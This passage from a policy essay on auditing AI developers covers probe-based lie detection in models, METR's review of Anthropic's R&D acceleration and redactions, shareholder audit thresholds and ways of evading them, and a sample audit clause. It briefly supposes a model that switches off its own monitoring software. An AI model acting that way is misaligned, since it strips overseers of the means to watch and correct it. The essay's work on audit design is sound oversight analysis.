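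The swapped answers are more worrying for outsiders because a probe given only the final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. An auditor who sees only the outputs may not be able to tell if a developer cheats this way. Access to the first hidden layer helped, probably because that layer retains information about the question that later layers have lost.

In the lie-detection audit, more data partly made up for less access. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. A developer that wanted to protect its secrets could use these figures to argue for showing the auditor one layer instead of all of them.

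How much access an auditor needed also depended on the model. The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral when it used just the text of the replies. Mistral was also the only model where extra data could make up for missing hidden layers, and deeper layers kept helping. A rule that set the same level of access for every model would give some auditors too little.

These results depended heavily on testing the probe on the type of lie it had learned to detect. With the most data and full access, its average score fell from 0.99 on that type to 0.67 on new types. On one new type, which involved a model changing its usual answer after a user stated a harmful intention, the probe scored 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, which is no better than guessing. More data often lowered scores on new types slightly, and more access did the same for some of them, perhaps because the probe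 had learned the peculiarities of its examples. Only extra compute helped consistently, with a probe 25 times larger scoring 0.03 higher on average.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that three tasks cannot represent all audits, and that two of them used very small models. The third used larger models but relied on benchmark data. A better method might also achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could do. But their charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look more reliable than they would be for an auditor with one attempt. The probes also learned from examples already labelled as honest or dishonest, which an auditor investigating an unreleased model might not have.

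The study covers only part of what the embedded evaluators can use. It did not test the value of training data, model weights, documents or interviews, though Apollo needs training data to judge whether training rewarded subversion. Its most useful advice for developers and legislators is to decide on access, data and compute together for each evaluation question. The published accounts of the autumn programmes give far more detail about access than about compute.

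### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's report of 5 November on the pace of Anthropic's development is the best recent example of what deep access can reveal. METR saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says it began before the embedded programme and is separate from it, so the report does not test the October terms.

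METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

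Outsiders could have learned part of this without access. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October. The earlier estimate is well within METR's confidence interval, so including the extra models did not change the estimate much.

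Access was more valuable for explaining the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered that number very uncertain. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so their change of mind is a good sign that they learned something from the evidence.

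METR could also judge how much weight Anthropic's internal evidence deserved. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, notes that the company, in contrast, had judged a model's research abilities mainly from a survey of 16 staff.

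The public can check much less of this than METR could. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which republishes METR's summary in German on uncutnews.ch, says that METR could also disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and that METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

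According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the review and it was not confident in this conclusion. Readers cannot examine the evidence and decide for themselves. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

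McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his argument that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. The argument about risk is serious and would apply even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy. But Anthropic does have one, and a reader cannot tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

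Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted version of an audit report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A regulator could then check whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions without giving competitors the roadmap. Anthropic has already accepted narrower redactions for METR's embedded team than it used in November. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR as promising to describe the scope, access and other limitations of that work openly, so readers should at least learn how much Anthropic withheld.

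## How the tests compare, how they are evaded and what makes them work

Among the eight cases in the table, only German and Dutch shareholders can get a court to send in an examiner.

| Case | Who qualifies | Test | Power gained | Who chooses the examiner | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware inspection | Any stockholder | One share and a proper purpose | Read listed records | No examiner | Most emails, and test results the board never saw |
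| Delaware PBC suit | Stockholders, alone or together | 2%, or $2 million if the company is listed and that is less | Sue over the balancing duty | No examiner | Anything the court does not order the company to disclose |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, alone or together | 3% | Bring a derivative suit | No examiner | Most emails, and arbitration papers under seal |
| Germany and the Netherlands | Shareholders, alone or together | Usually 1% or a fixed amount, plus grounds for suspicion | Have the company investigated | A court | In Germany, facts a judge lets the auditor omit |
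| Investor and supplier contracts | Whoever signs | Whatever the parties negotiate | Accounts, visits and sometimes technology | No independent examiner | Trade secrets from investors, and nearly everything from the public |
| EU financial customers | Firms that use the service for a critical function | No minimum spend | Audit the service | The customer or its supervisor | Most of the developer's wider safety work |
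| Illinois | Nobody has to ask | The developer's compute and revenue | A published summary of a yearly audit | The developer | What the developer redacts |
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations the developer invites | No stake, and at Anthropic no equity | Agreed access to systems and staff | The developer | Evidence the developer redacts |

Anthropic voluntarily lets METR see more than a court would let any shareholder see. An owner of even one share has an information right that Anthropic cannot cancel, but it covers little beyond board papers.

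The next table shows the value of the stake needed to meet each shareholding test at an imaginary company worth $1.4 trillion, with 13.3 billion shares, the same number as Anthropic. The table includes Austria. Its law, as reproduced by JUSLINE, lets holders of 10% petition for a special audit and offers no fixed amount as an alternative.

| Minimum stake | Where a rule uses it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
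| One share | Delaware inspection | About $105 |
| $2 million | Suit at a listed Delaware PBC | $2 million |
| 1% | German special audit, without the nominal-capital alternative | $14 billion |
| 2% | Suit at an unlisted Delaware PBC | $28 billion |
| 3% | Derivative suit at SpaceX | $42 billion |
| 10% | Austrian special audit | $140 billion |

Investors who can afford the larger stakes may not need the rights those stakes confer. In 2024 the activist fund Elliott bought 11% of Southwest Airlines for about $1.9 billion. Within months the airline agreed to appoint six new directors, five of whom Elliott chose. By contrast, Vladimir Gusinsky, who failed the airline's 3% test, had 100 shares.

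### Borrowed and hedged shares

A minimum stake is supposed to ensure that claimants lose money if the company does. Hu and Black's *Empty Voting and Hidden (Morphable) Ownership* (2006) explains how investors can avoid that risk and still vote. The paper defines "empty voting" as having more votes than economic ownership, which can be zero or negative. Hu and Hamermesh (2024), in *The Shareholder Franchise, Transformative Investor Changes, and Motivational Misalignments*, describe such mismatches among institutional investors as "increasingly pervasive".

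The investment firm Perry did this in 2004, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Perry Corp* (2009). The drug company Mylan had agreed to buy another, King, for 61% above its market price. Perry owned King shares and had bet against Mylan's, so it would profit if the purchase went ahead. But Mylan's shareholders had to approve the deal, and a large investor in Mylan opposed it.

Perry therefore bought 26.6 million Mylan shares, or 9.89% of the company, to vote for the deal. It bought 21 million of them from two banks, which agreed to cover any loss on the shares in return for any gain. It hedged the other 5.6 million by betting that Mylan's price would fall. The shares were worth about $492 million, but holding them cost Perry only $5.76 million after interest. Perry had almost a tenth of the votes on whether Mylan should pay that premium, and would lose nothing on those shares if Mylan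 overpaid.

The banks sold Perry the shares abroad or after hours so that other investors would not notice. The SEC charged Perry with failing to disclose its holding, not with casting votes on shares that carried no risk for it. Perry settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Someone could use the same method to pass a shareholding test. Perry paid about 1.2% of the shares' value. At that rate, 3% of the $1.4 trillion company would cost roughly $490 million instead of $42 billion, and $2 million of stock would cost about $23,000. The claimant would also need collateral. Perry gave the banks 15% of the price of the shares they sold it, which would come to $6.3 billion for the 3% stake. Few banks would want to hedge that much of one company's stock, so a test that requires a large percentage would still exclude almost everyone.

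Borrowing shares is simpler. If S is the value of the shares, r the annual fee and T the time in years, borrowing them costs

S × r × T.

The table uses an invented fee of 2% a year and ignores collateral.

| Minimum stake | One day | Three months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $110 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| $14 billion | $770,000 | $70 million | $840 million |
| $42 billion | $2.3 million | $210 million | $2.5 billion |

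If the law counts borrowed shares, they are a cheap way to pass a test that applies only on the day of filing. Under Southwest's bylaw, nobody may "institute or maintain" a suit without a 3% stake, which suggests that a claimant must keep the stake until the case ends. A rule against borrowed shares could also exclude genuine investors, because a pension fund that has lent out its shares may not count as their owner until it gets them back.

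Some claimants would profit from bad news. A fund with $2 million of stock and a $20 million bet against the company would lose $200,000 on the shares if the price fell by 10%, but would gain $2 million on the bet. It would have a strong reason to look for hidden safety failures, and also to exaggerate harmless problems.

Hedging matters less for an audit than for a vote. Perry's votes could have decided whether Mylan bought King, whereas someone who petitions a German court for an audit makes no decision for the company, and an independent auditor does the investigating. Hedging is a bigger problem where claimants read the records themselves or can be paid to drop a lawsuit.

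A rival could avoid appearing as the claimant by paying a small shareholder's legal fees and asking for a copy of whatever the shareholder obtained. Delaware's inspection statute does not expressly require shareholders to reveal who is paying. A confidentiality agreement would forbid sharing the records, though the company might struggle to prove a leak.

### Changing the threshold during a dispute

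Companies can make a test harder to meet after someone has complained. The dates in *Gusinsky v. Reynolds* (2026), a ruling on Southwest by the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, show how quickly this can happen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 April 2025 | Gusinsky sends Southwest's board his demand |
| 14 May 2025 | Texas permits thresholds of up to 3% |
| 16 May 2025 | Southwest adopts a 3% threshold |
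| 27 June 2025 | The board refuses his demand |
| 10 July 2025 | He sues |
| 17 March 2026 | The judge dismisses the suit |

Texas normally makes shareholders wait until the 91st day after a demand before suing, unless the board refuses sooner. Southwest needed only 18 days to change its bylaws. Gusinsky said the board did so because of his letter, but Judge Ed Kinkeade thought it just as likely that the board was responding to the new law. Gusinsky also brought a claim under the Texas constitution's open-courts guarantee. Kinkeade treated it as abandoned because Gusinsky's brief never argued it, so another shareholder could still raise it.

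A company can also defeat a percentage test by issuing shares. If a group has 3.2% and the company issues 7% more shares to other investors, the group's stake falls to 2.99%. A court might block a share issue whose main purpose was to stop a lawsuit, but AI developers raise money so often that this purpose would be hard to prove. A fixed-amount test avoids the problem unless the new shares also lower the share price.

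Shareholders can vote at a general meeting to cancel an audit they approved earlier. A ruling in Gesetze Bayern (2020), a Bavarian legal database, concerns a company whose shareholders approved a special audit on 7 June 2019 and voted to cancel it on 18 September. The auditor was to examine the conversion of 916,590 options into shares and a related payment of €760,000.

A company can change the law that applies to it by reincorporating in another state. Kinkeade described SB 29 as an incentive for companies to incorporate in Texas. But reincorporating there would not necessarily remove every lower threshold. FindLaw's *Texas Business Organizations Code § 21.958* shows that Texas had the same 2% or $2 million test as Delaware for suits over a PBC's public benefit. That text dates from before SB 29, so if Anthropic reincorporated in Texas and adopted a 3% bylaw, a court might have to decide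 which threshold applied.

A company that cannot deny a claimant access can still redact the important material. Redacting costs less than a lawsuit and makes the company look cooperative. The claimant might not know enough about the missing material to challenge its removal.

### When a group has to announce itself

Investors can combine their shares to meet many thresholds, but doing so may oblige them to reveal their plans. Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires anyone with more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting stock to disclose the holding. The section treats investors who act together to buy, hold, vote or sell shares as one person. Investors had ten days to file when Perry bought its Mylan stock, but since 2024 they have generally had five business days.

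A group that needs $2 million of Anthropic stock is far below the 5% threshold, but one that needs 3% of SpaceX could easily exceed it. The rule measures each class separately, and 3% of all SpaceX's shares would be about 5.3% of the ordinary Class A shares. It also counts all the shares the members own, so a fund with 4% of a class and another with 2% would together have 6%, even if each intended to use only half its shares to qualify.

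An agreement only to sue may not create such a group. An agreement to buy the missing shares probably would, and a promise not to sell before the court decides might. *Merger Arbitrage, Beneficial Ownership Reporting and Proxy Contests* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009) described the interpretation of these rules as still evolving in disputes where investors used derivatives, such as Perry's contracts with the banks. A cautious pension fund might decline to join because its lawyers could not rule out a violation.

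Large institutions have another reason to hesitate. If they invest passively, they can often disclose their holdings later and in less detail. An index fund that joined a group seeking new managers could lose this exception for its entire holding. The SEC found that Perry had wrongly relied on the exception, because it bought the shares to influence a merger.

A public filing also warns the company. If a Texas developer had no threshold for derivative suits, its board could read the filing and adopt one before the group went to court. But without disclosure, nobody would know whether a rival or a fund betting against the company was behind the group. Legislators could exempt groups whose only joint action was to request an audit, and require their members to disclose their interests confidentially to the court or regulator. Amazon and Google might not need the exemption at Anthropic, since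 their present shares carry no votes.

### Setting the amount

Letting claimants meet the lower of a percentage and a fixed amount keeps the threshold within reach as a company grows, but the fixed amount is hard to choose. Germany's government proposed a deliberately low threshold of €100,000 of nominal capital for suits against directors because earlier rules had achieved nothing even after gross breaches of duty, according to the bill in the Bundestag's archive. A low amount helps small investors, but it also lets a well-funded rival qualify. A $2 million threshold therefore needs a safeguard against abuse other than the size of the stake.

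A fixed amount also loses value over time. If prices rose by 3% a year, $2 million in 20 years would buy what about $1.1 million buys now. Indexing the threshold to consumer prices would prevent this. Indexing it to share prices would raise it much faster in a boom, and indexing it to the developer's own value would turn it back into a percentage test. Consumer prices are the safest choice, although the cost of hiring AI experts could rise faster, which would make the stake smaller relative to the cost of an audit.

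Aggregation lets small investors use a right that would otherwise belong only to the rich, but someone has to find them, check their holdings and replace anyone who sells. Counting people would be easier than adding up their money. Britain lets 200 members of a company ask for an investigation. Under that rule, 200 people could qualify at the $1.4 trillion company by buying one share each, for $21,000 in total, but a rival could do the same by buying one share for each of 200 employees.

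A holding period makes borrowing shares more expensive and keeps out people who buy in response to the news. But German and Austrian petitioners must also keep their shares until the court decides, which at Volkswagen meant giving up the freedom to sell for more than eight years. The German bill describes a similar problem with the country's old rules for shareholder meetings. Investors believed they could not sell their shares before a meeting, which discouraged foreigners from voting and reduced attendance. A short holding period before the request, with no duty to keep the shares afterwards, would do less damage.

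### Screening claimants

A purpose test can stop a wealthy rival or blackmailer. It is harder to apply than a share count because someone has to judge the claimant's motives, and the result depends on who judges. Texas leaves the decision partly to the company. Giving it to a judge is fairer but slower. An audit rule could avoid much of the argument over motives by requiring grounds for suspicion instead. A spiteful claimant may have good evidence, and an independent examiner can check it whatever the motive.

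Barring competitors would protect secrets more directly, but at Anthropic it would exclude Amazon and Google, which together hold 28% of the shares. Under a 3% test, the other shareholders would then need about 4.2% of the remaining shares. A bar might also miss an investment fund with a large stake in a rival. Letting competitors request an audit but see only the public report would keep more potential claimants. Competitors could still use requests to distract the developer's staff, so a limit on repeated requests would be sensible.

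### Choosing the examiner and protecting secrets

If a court or regulator appoints the examiner, the developer cannot pick a lenient one. But this does not increase the number of qualified examiners, and it can be slow. A German court took almost two and a half years to replace the first auditor at Volkswagen. A list of examiners who have already agreed to serve would save time, though their past work for developers could still cause disputes. A regulator may also face political pressure to go easy on an important company or hard on an unpopular one.

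Under secure review, the examiner could read everything at a protected site, and a judge or regulator would decide what to leave out of the public report. Developers would have less reason to withhold evidence because competitors would not see it. But readers would have to trust conclusions they couldn't check, as they did with METR's report on Anthropic, even if the examiner said which ones depended on omitted evidence. Giving more people access also increases the risk of a leak, which would do far more harm if it exposed model weights rather than meeting minutes.

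Setting a deadline for the examiner's report would address the delays seen at Volkswagen, but an uncooperative developer could exploit it. If the examiner has 90 days and the developer spends 60 of them looking for documents, the report will be thin. The developer should therefore have its own deadline for each request and face a penalty that grows with every day it is late. Even with prompt cooperation, an examiner might need months to explain why a model behaved dangerously, while checking whether the board received a test result could take a week.

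### Access for people with no stake

People harmed by an AI model who own none of its developer's stock need another way to seek an audit or information. The law could let them petition a regulator, or let a public official act for them, as Dutch law does. Since anyone could complain, the regulator would receive many complaints about wrong answers and rejected refunds, and would need power to dismiss them quickly. That power would also let a timid regulator dismiss a serious warning. Requiring a few hundred signatures would reduce complaints, but it would burden a single employee who has seen the evidence and cannot safely discuss it with colleagues. Employees could have their own confidential route.

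### A sample clause

The following illustrative clause combines the remedies above and assumes that a state gives an AI agency the power to order audits.

1. Holders of 1% of a developer's shares, or $2 million of them if that is less, may petition the agency for an audit. The agency raises the $2 million each year in line with consumer prices.
2. Holders may combine their shares. A share counts only if the holder has owned it for three months and would lose money if its price fell, after subtracting any hedges or bets against the company.
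3. Any 200 adults may petition without owning shares, and a current or former employee may petition alone and in confidence.
4. A competitor may not petition or fund a petition. Petitioners must tell the agency under oath who is paying them.
5. The petition must show credible grounds to suspect that the developer broke its published safety commitments or concealed a serious danger.
6. The thresholds in force when the developer first receives a written complaint apply until the audit ends.
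7. The agency decides within 30 days and appoints an examiner within another 30. The developer pays the agency, which pays the examiner.
8. The examiner may read any relevant record, test any relevant model and interview any employee under secure conditions. A judge decides what the public report leaves out.
9. The developer must answer each request within five business days or pay a daily penalty. The examiner reports within 90 days, and an appeal stops the work only if a judge expects serious and irreversible harm.

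Under this clause, several kinds of people could seek an audit of Anthropic.

| Person or group | Able to petition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pension fund with $5 million of stock | Yes, after three months | It exceeds $2 million |
| A hundred people with $20,000 of stock each | Yes, after three months | They reach $2 million together |
| A fund with $2 million of stock and a $20 million bet against it | No | It would profit from a fall |
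| Amazon or Google | No | Each sells competing models |
| The owner of one share | Only with 199 other people | The stake is too small |
| Two hundred victims of AI voice fraud | Yes, with grounds | They need no shares |
| An engineer at Anthropic | Yes, with grounds | Employees may petition alone |

If a newspaper reported that a model had switched off its own monitoring software, the pension fund might have grounds to petition, provided Anthropic had promised to prevent this or had hidden it. The fund could petition the next day. The agency would then have 60 days to decide and appoint an examiner, who would have 90 days to report. Anthropic could replace the model during those five months, but the examiner could test whether the new one had the same fault if the agency considered it relevant.

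The clause could fail before the examiner arrived. An agency with few staff might reject the petition rather than fight Anthropic's lawyers over whether a newspaper report was credible. Anthropic could also argue that Delaware law governs its shareholders' rights, because it is incorporated there and courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs. If a court agreed, the pension fund could no longer petition, but the 200 adults might still be able to because their right does not depend on owning shares.

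Some claimants could still cheat. A rival could recruit 200 people and pay them in cash, and a fund could place its bet against Anthropic through a foreign company that the agency did not know about. The oath would make cheating riskier but would not prevent it. The examiner's independence and the judge's control over the report would limit what the rival learned, but the examination could still take Anthropic months of work.

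Like the German procedure, the clause depends on somebody noticing a problem. Only a regular audit, like the annual one in Illinois, would bring in an examiner without a complaint, and that examiner might miss a hidden danger too. Even an examiner who found it could only report it, because the clause gives nobody the power to stop the model's release.
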